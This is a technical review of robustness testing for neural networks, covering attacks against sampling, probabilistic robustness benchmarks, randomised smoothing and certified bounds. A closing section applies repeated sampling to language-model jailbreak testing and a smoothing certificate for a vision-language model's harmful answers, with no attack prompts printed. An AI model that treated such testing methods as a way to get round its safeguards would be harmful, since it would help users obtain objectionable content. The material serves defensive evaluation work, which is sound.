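If PGD finds no failure on an image but a random draw within the same radius does, PGD missed a failing perturbation in the set it was searching. The measured robust accuracy is therefore too high by at least that one image. Athalye and colleagues list this among the signs of masked gradients and suggest checking for it with 100,000 or more random draws.

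A fair comparison between gradient attacks and random sampling requires the same norm, radius and limits on valid colour values for both, so Gaussian noise that exceeds the radius doesn't count. The tester should compare the results image by image, because an attack with the better average can still miss failures that sampling finds. If the model is random, a single wrong label may come from that randomness, so the tester should run the same perturbed image many times before counting a failure.

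*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports running PGD with 50 steps and 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 images, then trying 100,000 noise perturbations on each image that survived. The noise caused no failures.

That result is weak evidence that the attack works, because it rules out only gross defects. In the linear example, random noise of the same length as the shortest failing perturbation causes a failure with a probability of about $10^{-669}$, so sampling would find nothing even if PGD never moved from its starting point. The gap is also large in real networks at small radii, where Rossolini found far fewer failures with up to 700,000 random draws per image than with attacks. If sampling does find failures that the attack missed, the attack is broken.

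The tester should therefore check for other signs of a weak attack. An attack with many steps should find at least as many failures as one with a single step, and a larger radius should never reduce the number. Attacks without gradients should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing at that radius. If the measured robust accuracy is higher than that, the attack has missed failures.

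These checks take little effort and can reveal serious mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence called Sabre, whose original evaluation showed higher accuracy against 100 steps of PGD than against one step of the fast gradient sign method. The evaluation included no tests with random noise or gradient-free attacks. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

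Gaussian noise with a norm much larger than the attack radius provides another test of a defence. If the defence really moves the decision boundary away from the inputs, the linear formula predicts fewer errors under this noise too. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that others had already shown to rely on masked gradients, and none improved accuracy under noise. A defence that brings no improvement is suspect but may still work, since the attack-trained digit network resisted small perturbations even though its accuracy under noise fell.

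## What comparisons with gradient attacks have found, and which test to run

Two recent lines of work examine how the effects of random noise and gradient attacks differ in real networks. One measures how much can be inferred about a network's response to random noise from an attack's success. The other compares networks trained against noise with networks trained against attacks.

### Attacks and random draws at the same radius

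Rossolini tested both methods on the same correctly classified images at the same radius. The random search drew up to 700,000 perturbations per image, and an image counted as a failure if any of them produced a wrong label. This is the at-least-one-failure rate with N = 700,000, which is far more generous to random sampling than the average failure probability. On a ResNet-50, this rate was still well below the attacks' success rate except at large radii, where it came close.

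Part of the gap in the ℓ∞ tests probably comes from how the noise was scaled. Rossolini's method draws a normal number for each colour value, then rescales them all so that the largest equals the radius. Among the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, the largest draw is typically about 4.6 standard deviations, so a typical value ends up at less than a quarter of the radius. At a radius of 8/255, this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 2.6, compared with 7.0 for uniform noise from the ℓ∞ box and 12.2 for an attack that changes every value by the full radius. In the ℓ2 tests, the noise and the attack have equal lengths, and the method samples all directions exactly uniformly.

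### Noise tilted towards an attack

To learn whether perturbations similar to a successful attack's also fail, Rossolini mixes the attack's direction into random noise:

1. Run the attack and divide its perturbation by its ℓ2 length. This gives a direction v of length 1.
2. Draw a list g of independent standard normal numbers, one for each input value, and add κv to it.
3. Rescale the sum to the size r of the attack's perturbation, add it to the image and run the model.
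4. Repeat with fresh noise and record the share of wrong labels.

The expected share is the *directional perturbation risk*:

$$\mathcal R(x;v,\kappa,r)=\Pr_{g}\!\left[\text{the model fails on } x+r\,\frac{g+\kappa v}{\lVert g+\kappa v\rVert}\right].$$

The factor κ controls how strongly the noise tilts toward the attack. With κ = 0 the noise does not depend on the attack, and as κ grows the noise approaches the attack. Since g has a typical length of √d, the attack's direction accounts for about κ/√(d + κ²) of the mixture's length. Rossolini proposes the fourth root of d as a reference value for κ, which is about 19.7 for ImageNet and 7.4 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, this value puts only 5% of the noise's length along the attack's direction.

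Rossolini used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, four networks and six attacks. Besides the one-step fast gradient sign method and PGD, these included two attacks that carry momentum from one step to the next. One of the two, called PGN, also averages gradients over noisy points. The sixth is Rossolini's own *directional noisy attack*, which takes ten steps and at each one averages the gradient over ten draws of tilted noise. These are the results for a ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

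| Attack | Success rate | Failure rate of tilted noise, κ ≈ 19.7 | κ needed for a 25% failure rate | Share of noise length along the attack at that κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 | 39% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 | 33% |
| PGN | 100% | 8.0% | 52 | 13% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 100% | 11.8% | 37 | 9% |
| Fast gradient sign, 1 step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 | 8% |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 | 7% |

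PGD with 20 steps fools the network on every image, but the network nearly always keeps the correct label when noise is tilted only slightly towards PGD's result. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, misses about a tenth of the images, but noise tilted towards its result causes misclassification more than four times as often as noise tilted towards PGD's. Ranking attacks by success rate would therefore put the fast gradient sign method last, even though the directions it finds are harmful over a wider range.

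The one-step attack gave a higher figure than 20-step PGD in every comparison, which covered all four ImageNet networks at both radii in both norms and two CIFAR-10 networks. Extra steps did not always make the failures narrower, though. On the ResNet-50 in ℓ2 at radius 2.0, 20-step PGD gave 6.9%, compared with 5.4% for 5-step PGD.

The one-step attack's advantage may have another explanation. Noise with κ near 19 moves the image only a short way along v, so the test mainly measures how steeply the score rises close to the original image. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient at the original image, whereas PGD chooses a direction that works at the full radius, where the gradient may be quite different. PGD could therefore find a sizeable region of failures far from the image and still score badly on this test.

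Each directional risk is estimated from 256 draws, so an image with no failures can only be said to have a risk probably below about 1.2%. The averages over 2,000 images are much more precise. Even if every image failed on all draws or on none, the standard error of the 14.4% average would be about 0.8 percentage points, far too small to explain an 11-point gap.

The choice of κ is a more serious limit. Rossolini writes that the reference value is not meant to be optimal or universal and that the conclusions rest on the pattern across low values of κ. The tilt is small as a share of length, but uniform noise on an ImageNet photograph has only about a $10^{-86}$ chance of pointing that far towards a direction chosen in advance. The 14.4% therefore describes noise deliberately tilted towards a chosen direction, not the failure rate of a noisy camera.

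Rossolini also checked whether the same images fail under tilted noise and plain noise. The rankings agreed closely at κ = 2 and less closely at κ = 10, and the agreement was falling fast around the reference value. At κ = 5, the images with a risk near 100% were mostly those the network had classified with low confidence, and images classified with high confidence were almost always safe. A tester with little computing time could therefore start with the low-confidence images when testing against noise. This pattern did not hold at κ of 50 and above, so high confidence does not protect against an attack.

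The directional noisy attack needs 100 gradients per image, five times as many as 20-step PGD, and its advantage depends on its tilt setting. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, it made a VGG-16 network fail 28.9% of the time with the tilt set to 10 and 17.1% with it set to 100, compared with 19.4% for the plain one-step attack.

### Training against noise or against attacks

*PRBench*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, asks which kind of training makes a network robust to random noise. It covers 229 models, seven data sets and ten network designs. *Noise training* adds one random perturbation to each training image. *Adversarial training* runs a gradient attack on each image and trains the network on the result. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise or 10-step PGD in training, the results were:

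| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.1 | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 30 |

Adversarial training has the best result in every robustness column, even though it does not target random noise. Noise training improves results under noise but not against AutoAttack. Based on this pattern across the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues propose what they call a bold hypothesis, that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, so there may be little practical need for separate methods. They add that the hypothesis summarises their own experiments and does not mean the other methods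 are obsolete.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 11 percentage points. The probabilistic robustness columns don't reflect this drop because, unlike the AutoAttack column, they exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise. An adversarially trained network can therefore misclassify the difficult images and still score above 99%.

Multiplying each probabilistic robustness by the accuracy on unaltered images puts all the results on one denominator. The product is the average share of *all* test images that the network gets right both without noise and under it:

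| Training | No noise | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | **93.3%** | **85.6%** | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | **81.0%** | **79.5%** |

At radius 0.03, the adversarially trained network is now the worst of the three by nine points. It is the best only at radius 0.1. Training with Gaussian noise does better still, at 89.8% for radius 0.08 and 79.6% for radius 0.12, which equals adversarial training at the largest radius tested. These products count an image that the network misclassifies without noise as a failure even if noise corrects it, but such cases are unlikely to close a nine-point gap.

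For a large pre-trained network, noise training also does best at radius 0.1. A vision transformer with 307 million parameters classified 90.7% of all test images correctly both without noise and under it after standard training, 92.7% after noise training and 86.3% after adversarial training. A pass through the data took 82 seconds for standard or noise training and 950 seconds for adversarial training. Robustness to noise therefore requires no extra computation only if the user has already decided to train for robustness to attacks.

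The denominator also affects the benchmark's figures for generalisation. Zhang and colleagues report that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 is 11.4 points less robust to noise of radius 0.03 on test images than on training images. That is impossible if both percentages cover only correctly classified images, because the test result is 99.63% and the gap could be at most 0.37 points. The figure makes sense if the calculation covers all images, but then the gap mostly reflects errors the model makes without added noise.

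Some intermediate methods lose less accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' variant KL-PGD changes the loss that the attack maximizes. It had 87.55% accuracy on unaltered images, 44.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 96.54% probabilistic robustness at radius 0.1. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the failure in the widest failing region, which Zhao describes as looking for the widest peak of the loss instead of the tallest. It reached 86.35%, 44.01% and 97.01% on the same three measures, but each pass took 160 seconds.

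The benchmark also shows that testing with only a weak attack can overestimate worst-case robustness. A network trained on the most harmful of 20 random draws, the method of Robey and colleagues, kept 41.79% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 33.45% under 20 steps, but 0% under another gradient attack, by Carlini and Wagner.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a method that aims directly at the failure probability. It starts from an upper limit on p:

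$$p\;\le\;\frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\text{smallest loss at any failure}} .$$

The limit holds because every failing draw contributes at least the smallest loss a failure can have to the average. When a classifier fails, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.05, the failure probability is therefore at most 7.2%.

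Noise training lowers the average loss under noise. The new method uses 100 gradient-guided Langevin steps to draw perturbations that are small and harmful. It then gives each image in a batch the weight $e^{-\beta\,\text{loss}}$, so images with higher loss count for less. With enough draws per image and β = 0.42, the weights would cancel the sampling bias toward harmful perturbations and make the method equivalent to noise training. With β = 0, the method is adversarial training on sampled perturbations.

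In practice β is 0.001, because larger values would push the weights of difficult images almost to zero. An image with a loss of 10 then counts only 1% less than an image with a loss of 0. The method as tested is thus very close to its unweighted version. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports:

| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Probabilistic robustness at 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.2 |
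|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| New method without weights | 82.96% | 32.15% | 94.86% | 79.81% |
| New method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

The gain at 0.1 is small enough to be chance, but the gain at 0.2 is 3.6 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a larger network improved from 58.99% to 67.12% at 0.2. Another adversarial method, MART, had already reached 66.51% on the same test, with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under PGD fell in all four combinations of network and data set, by 13 points in the one shown.

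The evidence for the weights themselves is mixed. Adding them to ordinary PGD training raised the result at 0.2 by 3.2 points in one case and lowered it by 1.1 in another. Since the weights barely differ from each other, these changes may largely reflect random variation between training runs. The method is also slow, taking about seven minutes per pass and nearly 12 hours for a full run of 100 passes.

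These results count against the strongest reading of the *PRBench* hypothesis, that ordinary adversarial training leaves no room for improvement under noise. They also show that one kind of robustness can improve while the other declines. However, the method that produced the gain is itself a form of adversarial training, which fits Zhang and colleagues' milder suggestion in *PRBench* that researchers build on such methods.

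### The dispute over average and worst-case tests

Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst perturbation is too conservative because it sacrifices ordinary accuracy. Zhao similarly argues that worst-case testing is often unnecessary for large models in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. Zhao connects worst-case robustness with claims about security, and the failure probability with claims about safety and reliability.

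The opposing argument is that a low average failure rate offers no protection, because attackers search for the perturbations that make the model fail. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers both concerns, with one chapter on probabilistic robustness and three on jailbreaks, which are prompts that a hostile user designs to make a language model produce objectionable content.

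#### Accidental noise

Suppose a sorting machine photographs 10,000 objects a day, its camera adds uniform noise of radius 0.03, and nobody is attacking it. If the three ResNet-18 networks from *PRBench* performed on these photographs as they did on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network would make about 1,650 errors a day, the standard one about 740, and the noise-trained one about 670.

For this machine, the critics of worst-case testing are right. AutoAttack would have led the buyer to the worst choice. It scores both of the other networks 0%, so it can't show that one of them handles noise better.

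Adversarial training can still help when there is no attacker. If the camera's noise had a radius of 0.1, the adversarially trained network would make about 1,900 errors, the noise-trained one 2,250 and the standard one 4,150. Only a test with noise of the same size and kind as the camera's can show which network would make the fewest errors.

#### An attacker with limited queries

When an attacker can't see inside the model and can submit only a limited number of images, the at-least-one-failure rate is a suitable measure of the risk from someone who only retries, but it badly underestimates the risk from someone who learns from the model's answers.

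A linear classifier with 3,072 input values shows by how much. Let r be the length of the shortest failing perturbation, and suppose the system returns its scores along with the label. The attacker can use m queries to measure the slope of the score in m random directions, then combine those directions into one perturbation. By the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, this perturbation needs a length of about r√(3,072/m). Someone who submits m random perturbations instead needs much longer ones for an even chance of success:

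| Queries | Length needed by an attacker who learns the slope | Length needed for a 50% chance with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 18r | 37r |
| 100 | 5.5r | 23r |
| 1,000 | 1.8r | 17r |

With 1,000 queries, the learning attacker finds a failing perturbation close to the shortest possible, while random noise still has to be 17 times as long as the shortest to cause a failure. At a length of 5r, a single random draw would have a probability below $10^{-27}$ of causing a failure, so a stress test would report near-perfect robustness for a model that an attacker could make fail with a few hundred well-chosen queries.

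Real networks are not linear, and a system that returns only a label reveals less information. But an attacker may need just one query if a perturbation computed on a similar model also works on this one. The right test for this case is an attack with the same information and query limit as the attacker. A test with full gradient access may overstate the danger, and the average failure probability does not measure it.

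A low average doesn't protect against attackers who can search, but it does mean fewer errors under accidental noise, so the claim that it "protects no one" is too broad. A system exposed to both needs both tests, because good results on one can't make up for poor results on the other. Rossolini likewise recommends keeping attacks and adding a measure of noise risk to their results.

### Choosing and reporting a test

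Whatever the test, a reader can interpret the result only if the tester reports:

- the model version and the software settings
- how the tester chose the inputs, and the model's accuracy on them before any perturbation
- the perturbation distribution or the attack, with its norm, radius and clipping, and the typical ℓ2 length of the perturbations
- what counts as a failure, and which inputs the percentage covers
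- the number of inputs, the number of draws or steps for each, and the raw count of failures
- for sampled results, the interval, its confidence level and the rule for stopping

A short report can meet all but the first of these requirements: "We chose 2,000 photographs at random from last month's use, and the network labelled 1,880 of them correctly. We made five noisy copies of each of the 1,880 by adding uniform ℓ∞ noise of radius 8/255, clipped to valid colours, with a typical ℓ2 length of 7. The network mislabelled 47 of the 9,400 copies, or 0.5%. The 95% interval, clustered by photograph, is 0.3% to 0.7%. We fixed all sample sizes in advance."

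The table lists what each test adds to these requirements. Times assume 0.003 seconds per run of the model.

| Situation | Test to run | Claim it supports | Compute cost | What the report must also state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, known noise, a limit θ on the failure probability | Random draws with no failures allowed | p is below θ, with 95% confidence | About 3/θ runs, or 9 seconds for θ = 0.001 | θ, and that the tester fixed N in advance |
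| A product in use, known noise | A few draws on each of many inputs from actual use | The average failure probability in use, within an interval | 10,000 runs for 1,000 inputs with ten draws each, or 30 seconds | Where the inputs came from, and the clustering |
| Noise of unknown distribution | Several distributions, plus a search for a harmful one like that of Wang and colleagues | At least one distribution within the radius is this harmful | About an hour on one graphics card for small photographs | The family of distributions searched |
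| Failures rarer than about one in a million | Multilevel splitting with five to ten random seeds | An estimate of p, without a strict upper limit | Tens of millions of runs or more per input and seed | Samples, levels, moves and the spread between seeds |
| A user who retries without searching | N random attempts on each input | The at-least-one-failure rate for N attempts | N runs per input | N, and whether the attempts are independent |
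| An attacker with limited queries | A search without gradients under the same limit, plus perturbations computed on another model | The success rate of these particular attacks | At most the query limit for each input, plus the work on the other model | The limit, and whether the attacker sees scores or only labels |
| An attacker who has the model | AutoAttack, adapted to any defence | An upper limit on the share of inputs with worst-case robustness | Up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further runs per image with ten classes | Steps, restarts and checks for masked gradients |
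| An attack has succeeded, and the tester wants to know how isolated the failure is | Directional perturbation risk at several values of κ | How often noise aimed near that failure also fails | 256 runs per image for each κ, or 0.8 seconds | Each κ, and the result at κ = 0 |
| No failure within the radius is acceptable | Formal verification | Proof for each input on which the tool succeeds | Often too high for large networks | The inputs for which the tool gave no answer |

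## Randomised smoothing: using samples to guarantee a worst case

Even if every sampled perturbation is harmless, another one may make the model fail. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this problem by changing the model. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) replaced a classifier with a majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of the input. They proved that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change the outcome of the vote. Earlier forms of the idea, including PixelDP (the slow network in the PROVERO tests), gave guarantees only for shorter perturbations.

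### The vote and its radius

Start with any classifier, the *base model*. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image, and find the label that the base model is most likely to return. The *smoothed model* returns that label. If the label's probability under noise is at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed model gives the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

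$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The radius is 0.25σ for p = 0.6 and 2.33σ for p = 0.99. The theorem holds for any base model, whatever its size or design.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker shifts the image x by δ. The noisy copies now form the same bell-shaped cloud, but centred on x + δ. The worst base model is the one that loses the most votes through this shift. It can give other labels to a share 1 − p of the original cloud, and it does the most damage by choosing the points that become most common after the shift. At the point x + u, the shift multiplies the density by

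$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot u-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The most damaging points therefore fill the half-space beyond a plane perpendicular to δ. To cut off a share 1 − p of the original cloud, the plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Shifting the cloud by δ moves its centre ‖δ‖ closer to the plane, so the label's share of the votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). That share stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

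No larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the base model, because the model with the flat boundary loses the vote just beyond R. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the base model's nearest failure, whereas here it gives a radius within which the vote is guaranteed not to change.

### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute a network's exact vote shares, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

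1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base model on each and pick the most common label.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the base model returns that label.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the label's probability, with an error rate α of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base model labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound is 98.90%, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.1.

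The second sample has to be new, because a label chosen for its high count in one sample tends to be overrepresented there. If the first sample gives the wrong label, the method usually abstains, since that label will rarely make up more than half of the second sample.

The error rate applies to each image separately. Across the 500 ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues tested, the expected number of radii that are too large is at most 0.5.

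### How slowly the cap rises

Even if all n votes agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), which caps the radius at σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, the cap is:

| Samples | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1 million | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |
| 10 million | 99.999931% | 4.83σ |

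Going from 100,000 samples to ten million adds only about 1σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes 24 million.

Larger noise raises the cap but also hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs at several noise levels:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Correct label, guaranteed to this radius | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
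| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

For scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one colour value by 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The paper also reports 19% at radius 2.0 and lists σ as 0.5. These figures can't both be right if the test used the standard 100,000 samples, because the largest radius it could certify with that σ would be 1.9.

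Salman, Yang and colleagues improved these figures in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) by running gradient attacks against the smoothed model during training. The share at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%, and the share at radius 2.0 rose from 19% to 28%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base model gave noticeably worse guarantees.

### What the guarantee covers

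The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base model. The base model may label the original photograph "dog" even if it labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", and an attack on it can succeed well inside the certified radius. A company that certifies the vote but deploys the base model to save time has no guarantee for the model it is using.

The deployed system also has to estimate the vote from noisy copies. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. With 100 copies, the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can't change the winner but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system usually abstains.

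A stress test could use the same 100,000 draws. If the base model fails on 1,000 of them, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence that it fails on at most 1.1% of such noise. For CIFAR-10 photographs with σ = 0.5, this failure rate is an average over perturbations with a typical length of 27.7, so the base model could still fail on a perturbation of length 0.1. Smoothing uses the same count to show, with the same confidence, that no perturbation up to length 1.1 makes the voting model fail, but this guarantee doesn't apply to the base model.

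The two results can also give opposite impressions. A base model that fails on 30% of the draws would be a poor choice for a camera with this noise, but the vote would still have a guaranteed radius of 0.26. Zhao therefore classes smoothing as a way to find a safe radius, not as an estimate of probabilistic robustness.

### Other norms

An ℓ2 radius of R also guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, where d is the number of colour values. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.66/255, less than one step of the colour scale. The common test radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Guaranteeing that radius with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

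Other kinds of noise offer little improvement. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that when noise is independent and identically distributed across colour values, the largest ℓ∞ radius it can guarantee for every base model shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any noise distribution and finds that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal. Both results concern guarantees that hold for every base model, so a method that uses the structure of a particular network could do better.

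The uniform noise common in stress tests is especially unsuitable for randomised smoothing. Kumar and colleagues show that smoothing a d-dimensional input with noise from an ℓ∞ box of radius b can only guarantee an ℓ∞ radius below 2b/d. For a CIFAR-10 image and b = 0.1, that limit is 0.017/255.

### PROVEN: a bound without samples

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calculates a bound on the original network's failure probability. It starts from the *margin*, the correct label's output minus a wrong label's. Existing verification methods pass bounds through the network layer by layer to obtain a linear function that never exceeds the margin within an ℓ∞ radius ε. If this function is positive everywhere within the radius, no perturbation there can make the wrong label's output exceed the correct label's.

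PROVEN instead calculates how likely the linear function is to be positive under random noise. Let μ be its value at the original input and A the list of its weights. If μ is positive and the noise entries are independent, symmetric around zero and no larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\text{margin}>0]\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2\lVert A\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

A probability of 99.99% requires μ to be at least 4.3ε‖A‖₂. The worst-case guarantee requires μ to exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 28ε‖A‖₂ if all 784 pixels of a digit image have equal weight. With a fixed linear function, the radius could then grow by a factor of 6.5. But the linear function has to hold over the whole radius and becomes looser as the radius grows, so the actual gains were much smaller:

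| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

These are averages over ten images. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% would raise the first radius only to 0.05307, so the loose linear function is the main limit on the radius.

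The 99.99% is the share of random perturbations that leave the correct label with the highest score, not a confidence level, and it has no sampling error. A sampling test would need about 30,000 draws without a failure to support a similar claim with 95% confidence, but it would work on networks of any size.

### Fewer samples and larger models

The simplest way to save computation is to accept a smaller radius. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images. They added noise to the image, kept the question fixed and had a second language model label each answer "harmful" or "harmless". The radius measures how much an attacker can alter the image without changing the majority verdict.

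With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and half the radius with 10,000. The maximum possible radii, which require a unanimous vote, have almost the same ratios (61% and 47%), which suggests that most votes were nearly unanimous. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds.

This certificate does not cover changes to the text, and it depends on the grader. Seferis and colleagues prove that a tester can ignore the grader's errors if their rate is below 50%, but the proof assumes that the grader is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmful, and the grader labels half of them harmless, along with all the answers that really are harmless. It is wrong about only 30% of the answers, but it labels 70% of them harmless, so the majority vote is wrong.

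*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids the repeated noisy runs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues approximate the network as linear around the image, calculate how noise would spread its outputs and draw samples from that calculated distribution. They report nearly ten times less computation per image, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They present the result as a formal guarantee, but the Clopper–Pearson bound in their method covers only the error from sampling the calculated distribution. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, while noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97 on an ImageNet photograph, so the network's real vote could differ from the calculated one.

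*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) replaces most certificates with a check that takes less computation. The method runs the full procedure on a few hundred unlabelled images and uses the results to set a confidence threshold. It then approves a new image if the base model's confidence on one noisy copy is above the threshold. On average, an attacker can get the system to approve a changed label for at most 5% of future images. The rate can be higher for particular kinds of image, so this guarantee is weaker than a certificate for each image.

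The loss also grows with the radius. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 56% of images passed the quick check at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing. At radius 0.5, the figures were 29% and 55%. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a version that runs the full procedure whenever an image fails the quick check. With this version, 72% of images passed at radius 0.14, but it still needed an average of 829 runs per image.

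A different approach needs no samples at all. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with one to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A short perturbation can then change the outputs only slightly, so the gap between the two highest outputs gives a guaranteed radius after a single run. Zargarbashi and colleagues list these ImageNet results at radius 0.14:

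| Method | Correct and certified | Runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 2,000 | For each image, with a small chance of error |
| Cheap check, ResNet-50 | 48.5% | 51, including 50 to choose the label | On average over images |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 41.2% | 1 | For each image, without sampling error |

The networks differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. LipNeXt also requires a specially designed network, whereas smoothing works with any classifier that handles noise well.

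## Repeated sampling of language models

Randomised smoothing takes a vote, so it can tolerate a few bad answers. A chat assistant usually gives its user a single sampled answer, and for some requests one harmful answer among thousands of refusals is a serious failure. The model's output is also random even when the prompt is fixed, and the perturbations are discrete edits with no natural radius. Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, where a harmful answer to a harmful request counts as a success for the attacker and a failure of the model.

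### Rewording and re-running

A tester can vary the wording of a request or run the same wording again. Suppose two models each give 20 answers to each of ten wordings of one request, and both fail on 20 of the 200 answers. Model A fails twice on every wording. Model B fails every time on one wording and never on the other nine. A user who picks one wording at random and repeats it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one failure from model A and a 10% chance from model B. A user who uses a new wording for each of 20 tries has an 88% chance with either model.

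This design separates the two sources:

1. Choose a set of requests and write J wordings of each, with checks that the meaning stays the same.
2. Run every wording n times, with a new random seed each time and the settings that the product uses.
3. Grade all the answers with one fixed grader.
4. For each request, compute the failure share of every wording, p̂_j, and split the variance:

$$W=\frac1J\sum_{j}\frac{n}{n-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j),\qquad B=\operatorname{Var}_j(\hat p_j)-\frac{W}{n}.$$

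5. Average W and B over the requests.

W is the variance from re-running, and B is the variance from rewording. Model A has a W of 0.095 and an estimated B just below zero, which the tester treats as zero. Model B has a W of zero and a B of 0.1. Separating W from B requires at least two wordings and at least two runs of each. This design measures how much re-running and rewording each contribute to failures, whereas the permutation test of Rauba and colleagues, described earlier, detects whether a rewording shifts the answers.

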